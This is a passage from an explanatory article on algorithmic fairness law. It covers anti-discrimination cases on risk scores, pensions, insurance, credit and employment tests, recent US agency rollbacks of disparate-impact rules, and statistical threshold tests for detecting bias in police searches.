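*Loomis* is also a narrower precedent than it may seem. Loomis pointed to *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court would not accept loose generalisations from statistics about young men's drinking. That decision rested on equal protection, but Loomis had not made such a claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection. The Wisconsin court also told judges not to let a COMPAS score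 determine a sentence, and required a warning that nobody had yet completed a study of how well the tool worked in Wisconsin.

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute 14.84% more than men for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. Everyone accepted the statistics, but in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the practice violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans sex discrimination in employment.

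The department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. The Court replied that the statute protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman would have received smaller pay cheques throughout her career with no compensating benefit. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage someone it doesn't fit. It added that part of the difference in life expectancy might exist because men smoked more.

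As an argument about probability, this goes too far. Nobody knows in advance which women will die young, and if exceptions to an average made it unfair to use the average, every risk score would be unfair. The Court's main reason for singling out sex was that Congress had done so. It didn't object to averages in general. It observed that group insurance routinely makes fit people subsidise unfit ones, and that only habit makes a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair.

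The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). An EU directive barred insurers from varying premiums and benefits by sex, but let countries make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made an exception for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it.

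The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, defended the exception by arguing that men and women with different insured risks are not in comparable situations, so the law need not treat them alike. This is close to the reasoning behind the single-threshold rule. The Court answered that comparability depends on the law's purpose. The directive was meant to equalize premiums for men and women, so it already treated them as comparable, and an exception with no time limit worked against that purpose. The Court declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

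The Court did not go as far as its adviser, Kokott, who had argued that sex deserves the same protection as race because people cannot choose either. She thought it would plainly be unacceptable for a health insurer to use differences in skin cancer risk to set premiums by skin colour, however good the data were. She also cited the American Supreme Court's pension ruling in support.

*Manhart* left more room for insurers than the European ruling did. The American Court said that an employer could give men and women equal sums at retirement and let them buy pensions on the open market, even if women's monthly payments were smaller. The European ruling applied to the insurance market itself, but it did not ban all medical distinctions between the sexes. Under the directive's preamble, differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination.

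The outcomes of these cases depended mostly on which law each court was applying, so they don't establish a general rule about accurate statistics. The Wisconsin court counted accuracy in favour of using sex, while the other two courts accepted or assumed that the averages were real and still ruled against using it.

Someone who favours a single threshold on true risk can reasonably accept a pension fund that ignores sex and still object to a court that does. The fund's members share the cost, and each man pays a little more than his own pension is expected to cost. If the court with 1,000 defendants ignores sex, the 300 women go to jail as a result.

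### Credit and race

American credit law generally bars lenders from using group membership in a score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The rules under the Act allow a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant, but they make no such exception for race or sex.

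A lender that obeys these rules may have to refuse people it would accept under a more accurate score. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is 15% or more, and that among equal numbers of men and women with the same file, 20% of the men and 12% of the women would default. A score that ignores sex puts everyone in this group at 16%, so the bank refuses them all, including the women, whose 12% risk is below its threshold. The bank could look for other information that distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones, but it cannot lawfully add sex to the score.

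American courts apply a stricter test to official decisions that use race than to those that use sex, so the reasoning in *Loomis* doesn't automatically extend to a tool that uses race. In 2023, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering applicants' race, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. Developers of risk tools in medicine, criminal justice and elsewhere have generally avoided using race and sex.

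Hellman nevertheless argues, in the article on measuring fairness discussed earlier, that American law does not forbid every use of race in an algorithm. She distinguishes setting different cut-offs by race from using race to interpret other facts about a person. For example, if police stop black people more readily, two past arrests may indicate a lower risk for a black defendant than for a white one, as they did for people from the heavily policed neighbourhood in the previous section. A score that uses race could then lead the court to release the black defendant and jail the white one.

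Hellman compares this with uses of race that courts have allowed, such as collecting racial data or searching for a suspect whose race a witness has described. The comparison with a suspect is imperfect because a witness describes one person, while a defendant's risk score is based on what happened to other people of his race. The white defendant in the example could also complain that he would have gone free had he been black with the same record. That resembles the test in *Manhart*, where the Court asked whether the women would have been treated differently but for their sex.

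One can reply on Hellman's behalf that both defendants faced the same 25% threshold, and that if the court had ignored race, it would have jailed a black defendant on evidence weaker than it looked. The disagreement is partly about whether equal treatment requires the same decision for the same record, which would bar the court from using race, or the same decision for the same risk, which may require the court to use it.

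Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie defend a different use of race in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020). They worry that race still affects the scores of blind tools through proxies. Since developers can't remove every proxy, Yang and Dobbie propose using race while building the tool but not when scoring people. In one version, the developer fits a model that includes race, which separates the effect of race from the effects of the other features. The tool then scores everyone as if they had the same average value for race. In the other, the developer fits the model only to white defendants and applies it to everyone.

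The defendants whose risk was 28% if they were black and 20% if they were white can illustrate the first method. Say half of them live in a district where 90% of residents with this record are black, and the other half live where 90% are white. The district has no effect on risk, but a blind model will use it as a proxy for race and give scores of 27.2% and 20.8%. The court would then jail everyone in the mostly black district, including white residents with a 20% risk. Yang and Dobbie's method estimates the district's effect while accounting for race. That effect is zero, so everyone gets a score of 24% and the court releases them all.

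Yang and Dobbie argue that this respects equal protection better than ordinary blind tools do, because neither race nor its proxies can raise anyone's score. In data from New York City's pretrial system, both of their methods led to substantially fewer detentions of black defendants than common algorithms did. Critics can still object that the developer has to classify people by race to build the tool, even if two defendants who differ only in race always receive the same score.

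Yang and Dobbie's proposal also conflicts with a single threshold on true risk. In the example, the court releases black defendants whose risk is 28%, above its 25% threshold, because the method deliberately discards the part of the prediction that comes from race. Hellman's argument would let a court use race to estimate risk more accurately, while Yang and Dobbie would let a developer use it to keep racial differences in risk out of the score.

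## Does the law require the same threshold for every group?

Most legal systems accept that law should not vary with a person's race or sex, but lawyers interpret this principle in at least three ways. *Anticlassification* forbids officials to consider group membership at all. The *same-standard* reading lets them consider it if they hold everyone to one test. *Antisubordination* forbids rules that keep a disadvantaged group in a low position, even rules that apply to everyone. Justice John Marshall Harlan drew on both antisubordination ("There is no caste here") and anticlassification ("Our Constitution is color-blind") in 1896, when he dissented from the US Supreme Court's approval of segregated railway carriages.

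The readings can conflict. In the previous section's example, defendants with the same record have a risk of 28% if they are black and 20% if they are white, and the court knows their race.

| What the court does | Ignores race? | One cut-off on true risk? | Who goes to jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race in the score, with a 25% cut-off for everyone | No | Yes | All the black defendants |
| Leaves race out of the score, with a 25% cut-off for everyone | Yes | No | Nobody |
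| Uses race in the score, with cut-offs of 30% for black and 25% for white defendants | No | No | Nobody |

The single-threshold rule meets the same-standard reading by definition. It meets anticlassification only if the court can estimate true risk without using race. Whether it meets antisubordination depends on its effects. In the table's example, a court following the rule jails only members of the group historically excluded from good schools and jobs. In diabetes screening, the same rule would get more Asian patients a useful test.

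### Race-specific cut-offs under the US Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids American states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". When a government treats people differently by race, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to prove that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for distinctions by sex is somewhat easier to meet. These rules bind public bodies, including criminal courts, while statutes govern private banks and employers.

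Corbett-Davies and colleagues predict that race-specific thresholds "would likely trigger strict scrutiny". Under such thresholds, a white defendant could truthfully complain that the court had jailed him but released an equally risky black defendant. They say one advantage of a single threshold is that it satisfies "a core constitutional law rule".

Government policies sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In *Fisher v. University of Texas at Austin* (2016), the case that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite for the test, the Supreme Court upheld a university's use of race in admissions. But in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), it struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for judges to measure, that the racial categories were imprecise, and that the programmes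 relied on stereotypes and had no end point. It also pointed out that when places are limited, favouring some applicants disadvantages others. It said that, outside higher education, it had previously recognised only two compelling interests: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing immediate danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

A court that set group thresholds to equalise false positive rates could measure its aim exactly, which Harvard could not. But a numerical target for racial groups comes close to the racial balancing that the Supreme Court calls "patently unconstitutional". The people who would lose are also easy to identify. When the invented court had to jail 55 people from each group, it jailed 15 people from A with a 10% risk and released 15 from B with a 30% risk. A county that had proved discrimination by its own police could argue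 that it was remedying a specific wrong, but it would still have to explain why it needed a different threshold for all black defendants, including those whom the police had treated properly.

*SFFA* did not involve risk scores, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it makes the 2017 prediction safer.

### When one threshold can still be unconstitutional

Using one threshold for everyone may still violate equal protection, because judges also ask what information goes into a decision and why officials chose the rule.

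A score that uses race is a racial classification even if the cut-off is the same for everyone. A government would probably have to defend it under strict scrutiny, and the Court's objection to stereotypes in *SFFA* would make that difficult. If race helps to predict the outcome, the single-threshold rule that tracks true risk most closely is therefore also the most likely to lose in court. A score that leaves out race is safer legally, but it can hold groups to different thresholds on true risk.

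If the score is blind, a challenger normally has to prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a verbal test for police recruits that black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. It held that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It explained that officials act with a discriminatory purpose only if they choose a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

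A court can therefore use one threshold and jail 40% of one group and 70% of another without violating the Constitution, so long as nobody chose the rule in order to jail more of the second group. Under the same doctrine, a single threshold can be unconstitutional if its purpose is discriminatory. The official described earlier used one cut-off and calibrated scores, but he had an unconstitutional purpose, since he gave every white defendant the average score so that they would all fall below 30%.

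Officials could misuse the threshold in the same way. If the invented court lowers its threshold from 25% to 15%, it jails everyone in group C instead of a tenth of them, but no additional people from group A. An official who disliked group C could choose 15% and say that he was being tough on crime. His threshold would be the same for everyone, and a defendant from group C would have to prove his motive for choosing it.

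Applying the same rule to everyone can also be unconstitutional if officials enforce it unequally. In the 1880s, San Francisco required a permit for laundries in wooden buildings. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly all the non-Chinese ones. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that this violated equal protection, although the ordinance didn't mention race. Judges who followed a risk score for black defendants but overrode it for white ones could be challenged on the same ground.

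The law is less clear when officials consider race for a benign reason but apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose a county chooses between two equally accurate blind scores and picks one because using it would jail fewer black defendants. The nearest recent case concerned a selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, which dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. Parents claimed that the county meant to admit fewer Asian Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. The county choosing between scores would therefore have a fair chance of winning, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

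### Cut-offs in employment tests

American employment law is more explicit. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended race-norming, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Some computer scientists now design their methods around such rules. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, allow only one cut-off because they regard group-specific cut-offs as illegal in hiring and lending. They try to reduce inequality by adjusting that cut-off. They choose the level with the lowest weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate, and the gap between groups in the true positive rate. If that level would select more people than there are places, they raise it until the numbers fit. The number of places determined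 the cut-off in more than 80% of the settings they tested.

Changing the level of a shared threshold is often a poor way to close a gap between groups. In the invented court, the groups' shares of future offenders detained differ by 19 percentage points at a threshold of 25% and by 26 points at 50%. The gap disappears only when the court detains everyone or nobody.

Section 106 also differs from a single threshold on true risk, because it requires the same cut-off score even when that score corresponds to different chances of success in different groups. In the earlier example of Einhorn and Bass's equal risk model, the test was less accurate for group B, so the employer needed a higher predicted performance from B than from A to ensure the same chance of success. If the groups are races or sexes, Section 106 forbids those two cut-offs. A common cut-off would comply, although applicants in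 A would then need a higher chance of success than applicants in B to be selected.

Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. The FBI required male trainees to do at least 30 push-ups and female trainees at least 14. Jay Bauer sued after he did 29. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different numbers for men and women if the numbers reflect physical differences between the sexes and are equally hard for each to meet. On that reasoning, different numbers can amount to the same standard, much as different cut-offs did for Einhorn and Bass.

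### The same standard of proof for every plaintiff

Courts set thresholds for how much evidence a plaintiff needs, and several appeals courts required more from plaintiffs who belonged to a majority group. These plaintiffs had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the defendant was the unusual employer who discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth services department, faced this requirement when she claimed that the department had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The department gave the job she wanted to a lesbian and her old job to a gay man.

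In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that judges may not hold majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard of evidence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects "any individual".

The appeals courts' rule looks like a group-specific threshold, but one could defend it as applying a single threshold to the true probability. If employers rarely discriminate against heterosexual people, the same evidence might make discrimination less likely in Ames's case than in a gay plaintiff's. The Supreme Court held that the statute does not distinguish between the two kinds of plaintiff. *Ames* therefore supports applying the same test to the same evidence, which is closer to anticlassification than to a common cut-off on probability. The case concerned proof of intentional discrimination, not whether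 a neutral test with unequal results is lawful.

### Can an accurate threshold justify unequal results?

*Disparate impact* is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of black men had finished high school. The company had not studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and people it had hired without diplomas were doing the same jobs well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal unless they related to the job, even if the company meant no harm.

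Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with a less unequal effect, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

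Suppose the two invented groups are job applicants, and the risk is each applicant's chance of failing at the job. An employer who rejects anyone with a risk of 25% or more hires 60 people from A and 30 from B. B's hiring rate is half of A's. Under a rule of thumb in the federal government's 1978 guidelines on employment tests, a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of an adverse effect.

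The employer has a good defence, because he applies one cut-off to an accurate estimate of who will fail. But he could lose if he ignored useful information. With the longer file from the section on true risk, he would hire 80 people from A and 60 from B, and everyone he hired would still have a risk of failing below 25%. B's hiring rate would rise from 50% to 75% of A's. If the extra information were cheap and reliable, the plaintiff could argue that using it was the better alternative.

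The level of the cut-off may also need legal justification. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and far fewer women than men could do it. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the authority had to show that its cut-off reflected the minimum ability the job requires, not just that faster runners make better officers. The authority later persuaded the courts that the cut-off met this standard.

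An employer can't abandon a valid test just because of racial differences in the results. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

The two doctrines correspond roughly to the two ways of breaking the single-threshold rule. The ban on disparate treatment covers decision-makers who use different cut-offs for different groups. Disparate-impact law can apply to those who use one cut-off with a poor measure of risk, but only if the measure harms a protected group.

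### What federal agencies have changed

Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April of that year, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to reassess their current cases, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The main steps since then are:

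- On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money.
- On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026), the Department of Housing and Urban Development, proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act.
- On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule on credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removes the "effects test" from the regulation and declares that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
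- On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional.
- On 23 July 2026, the Education Department rescinded its own standard, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, and HUD (2026) proposed to remove the doctrine from its Title VI rules as well.

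The new credit rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which allow lenders to offer credit to people they would otherwise refuse. It bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, which closes one of the few legal routes to a more lenient threshold for a disadvantaged group.

The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines on employment tests. Its agenda projected a final decision for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

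Agencies cannot repeal statutes, and disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the June opinion neither amends the statute nor binds courts. As the housing organisation NLIHC notes, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) adds that HUD does not call those claims invalid but would leave them to the courts.

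Mortgage lenders therefore still face such claims. The credit rule matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Even there, state law may apply. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections.

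Both sides have gone to court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the credit rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

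### Does disparate impact force people to use race?

The federal agencies make a similar argument. HUD reasons that an organisation can avoid liability only by checking its results by race, and will then be tempted to change its decisions until the results are equal. It cites *SFFA* to argue that the Constitution prohibits this conduct, and complains that the law "seems to both forbid and require the same conduct".

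The strength of this argument depends on how easily an employer can defend a good test. An employer who could always defend one cut-off on a well-measured risk would have no need to favour anyone. But validating a test costs money, a lawsuit costs more, and a nervous employer might find it cheaper to hire by quota. The agencies have identified a real incentive to use quotas, but they leave out the incentive to look for better information. In the example with the longer file, B's hiring rate rose and nobody's race affected the decision.

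An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel would make it much easier for employers to defend their tests. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the opinion treats these tests as "presumptively job-related" and would rule out only those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Former EEOC leaders object that it relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority in that case reconciled the two doctrines.

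If courts adopted this presumption, an employer could use one cut-off on a mediocre test with little fear of losing in court. That would remove most of the race-conscious pressure that HUD complains about, but also much of the legal pressure to measure risk well, which supporters of a single threshold have reason to want.

HUD tried a compromise in its 2020 rule, which a court blocked before it took effect. The rule would have given some protection to policies that predict a legitimate outcome, such as default, if the predicted outcome did not differ between similarly situated people in different groups. This is unusually close to a single threshold on true risk for a federal regulation, though not identical. Plaintiffs could still have won by identifying a less discriminatory policy that worked as well at no materially greater cost.

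### European and British law

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and neither requires proof of intent. Treating someone worse because of ethnic origin is direct discrimination, which a decision-maker can rarely justify. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The decision-maker can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

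*CHEZ* (2015) shows how this test applies to predictions about groups. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said people in the district often tampered with them. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there and was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter and that the practice stigmatised everyone who lived in the district.

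The Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for ethnic reasons. If not, the national court had to decide whether less harmful methods would work and whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the company's aim. The company could therefore lose even if its estimate of tampering was accurate for the district and it used the same cut-off everywhere. This test goes further than the American one for employers, under which courts consider business necessity and alternatives but don't expressly weigh the employer's gain against the group's loss.

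Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar structure. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for unknown reasons. The court held that the candidates did not have to explain the gap to make the employer justify the test.

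British public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. So the duty can require an authority to check a tool before anyone proves that it has caused harm.

European law gives more room than American law to *positive action*, which means measures to help a disadvantaged group, but it rarely permits a lower cut-off:

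- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because employers could make an exception for a particular man.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex.

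European law lets an employer use sex to choose between candidates of equal merit, subject to safeguards, but not to prefer someone with weaker qualifications. This departs from the single-threshold rule only at the cut-off. If two candidates have the same chance of success and there is one job, the employer may use group membership to decide instead of choosing at random.

Britain has a similar tie-break for hiring and promotion. Cheshire Police treated all 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then gave preference to candidates from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, sued and won in 2019. The employment tribunal found that the applicants were not equally qualified, and that the force had hidden the differences by reducing the results to pass or fail. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows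 how an employer could get around any rule about ties by counting a wider range of results as equal.

### Huq's criticism of constitutional doctrine

Aziz Huq co-wrote the 2017 paper that cited constitutional law as a reason to use a single threshold. Two years later, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, he argued that equal protection doctrine is badly suited to judging algorithms. Under that doctrine, courts look mainly for racial classifications and discriminatory purposes, and Huq thinks neither is a good guide to the harm a risk tool can do to a racial minority.

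Purpose is hard to find when many people contribute to a tool. One company may collect the data, another may build the model, and a county may buy it to save money. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods whose residents were equally likely to offend, the court jailed everyone in the heavily patrolled one because its residents had more recorded arrests. If most of them were black, the harm would be large, but nobody involved may have intended it.

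Whether a tool uses race can also be a misleading guide to its effects. Removing race from a tool may change none of its decisions if race adds nothing to the prediction. Or a tool may use race to recognise that two past arrests indicate less risk for a black defendant whom the police stop more often, and so keep him out of jail. Courts would apply strict scrutiny to that tool, but not to a race-blind tool that jailed him. Huq would rather judge a tool by its total effect on the minority.

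Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein had taken a partly contrary view in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove because investigators can examine the training data, see what outcome the developer chose to predict and rerun the tool with different inputs, which nobody can do with a judge's mind. Corbett-Davies and colleagues likewise observe that an algorithm's thresholds are directly visible, whereas researchers have to infer a human decision-maker's from statistics.

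This is a good answer for tools that someone has rigged, if the owner has kept the records and a court orders their release. The official who pooled white defendants' scores, for example, would struggle to justify his code. But the answer doesn't address Huq's point about unintended harm, which remains lawful under *Washington v. Davis* even when investigators can see it clearly.

Disparate-impact law constrains criminal courts less than employers. This weakens, for those courts, the argument that the Constitution need not forbid every harm because legislatures can deal with the rest through such law. Title VII does not cover bail decisions. Title VI can apply to courts that take federal money, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Defendants therefore had to rely on federal agencies to enforce the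 disparate-impact rules, and the Justice Department deleted its own rules in December 2025.

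## How can one tell whether decision-makers apply one threshold?

A driver who sues the police for searching black people on weaker evidence than white people has to prove that they do so, but officers don't write down how likely they thought it was that someone was carrying drugs. Their records usually show only whom they stopped, whom they searched and what they found. Researchers use several methods to infer thresholds from such records, and these sometimes produce opposite results for the same police department.

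### Comparing rates

The *benchmark test* compares how often decision-makers select people from each group. If officers search 5% of the black drivers they stop and 3% of the white drivers, the test suggests discrimination against black drivers. But a larger share of the black drivers may have given officers a good reason to search. Researchers can compare drivers of the same age in the same place, but they can't adjust for what an officer noticed but did not record, such as a driver's nervousness. Adjusting for too much can also hide discrimination. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people, comparing people with equal arrest records leaves out the harm those extra arrests do.

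Becker proposed comparing success rates instead, a method now called the *outcome test*. If a bank's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably set a stricter standard for black applicants. For police searches, the success rate is the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. A lower hit rate for black drivers than for white drivers suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

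Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple case of infra-marginality, in which the outcome test gives the wrong answer. Suppose every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, every black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. If they search everyone with a chance of at least 10%, the hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The outcome test suggests discrimination against black drivers, although officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

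The benchmark and outcome tests can also agree and both be wrong. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44%. Both tests suggest discrimination against red drivers, which would be correct if the thresholds were 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But if the blue drivers' risks are more spread out, thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue produce the same four figures, and officers are then searching blue drivers on weaker evidence. More data of the same kind from these two groups would not show which explanation is right.

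### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues designed the *threshold test* to estimate the cut-offs themselves. They need four facts about each stop: the driver's race, the police department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found anything. The method then works as follows:

1. Count the stops, searches and finds for each race in each department.
2. Assume that each driver has some probability of carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. For each race in each department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. One number sets its average and another sets how tightly the drivers cluster around it.
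3. Assume that officers search exactly when the probability reaches a threshold for that race and department. The search rate is then the share of the curve past the threshold, and the hit rate is the average probability within that share.
4. Have a computer generate thousands of combinations of curves and thresholds that fit the counts well. The average threshold across these combinations is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

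With four races and 100 departments, there are 400 thresholds and 400 curves, and each curve needs two numbers. The researchers therefore have 1,200 unknowns but only 800 search and hit rates. They reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each curve combines an effect of race with an effect of the department. For example, if the average black driver has twice the odds of carrying contraband as the average white driver in one department, the same must be true in all of them. This assumption lets the researchers choose between explanations that they couldn't distinguish using a single department's figures, but it may be false.

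They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Officers apparently searched black and Hispanic drivers when the probability of finding contraband was less than half what they required for white drivers. They searched Asian drivers less often than white drivers but with a lower hit rate, so the simple tests give conflicting results. The threshold test showed little difference between these two groups.

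In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, with hit rates of 16% and 13%. The outcome test indicates discrimination against white drivers because their hit rate is lower. The threshold test indicates discrimination against black drivers because it estimates a search threshold of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers. In the fitted model, the share of drivers with a risk above 20% is four times as large among black drivers as among white drivers, which raises the hit rate for black drivers.

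Some independent evidence supports that explanation. In Raleigh, searches prompted by the sight of suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers, and across the state such searches found contraband 52% of the time. Simoiu and colleagues also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research. This is a weaker reason, because a test for bias is not much use if people accept only the results they expect.

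The gap between the thresholds persisted when the researchers analysed the data separately by year, time of day, and the driver's age and sex. The thresholds were nearly equal, as expected, when they replaced race with the day of the week. When they counted only searches that required probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the thresholds rose to 40% for white, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for black drivers.

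The researchers could not check what officers expected to find. If officers search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana, and more often suspect black drivers of carrying cocaine, the average thresholds would differ by race even if officers treated all drivers suspected of the same offence alike.

### A faster version, and a test at dusk

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. They assumed that the signals from armed and unarmed people each follow a bell curve, with a higher average for armed people. The change cut the time for one analysis from 5,977 seconds to 42. The speed was useful because they ran the test almost 100 times to check their results.

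One study applied a fast and a slow version of the threshold test to records of 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2008 to 2012. The estimated thresholds for frisking people, or patting them down for weapons, were consistently lower for black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white ones. The two versions gave very similar thresholds, with a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that the choice of curve has little effect on the results, but both versions rely on many of the same assumptions.

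Pierson and colleagues also studied the decision to stop someone, which is harder because the police keep no record of people they walk past. They used census figures and assumed that officers were equally likely to meet anyone living in a precinct. Among about 723,000 stops for suspected possession of a weapon, the thresholds were roughly 6% for white, 2% for Hispanic and 1% for black pedestrians. Residents are not always the people on the street, so the researchers halved and doubled the assumed share of white pedestrians. The threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians and between 0.8% and 1.2% for black pedestrians.

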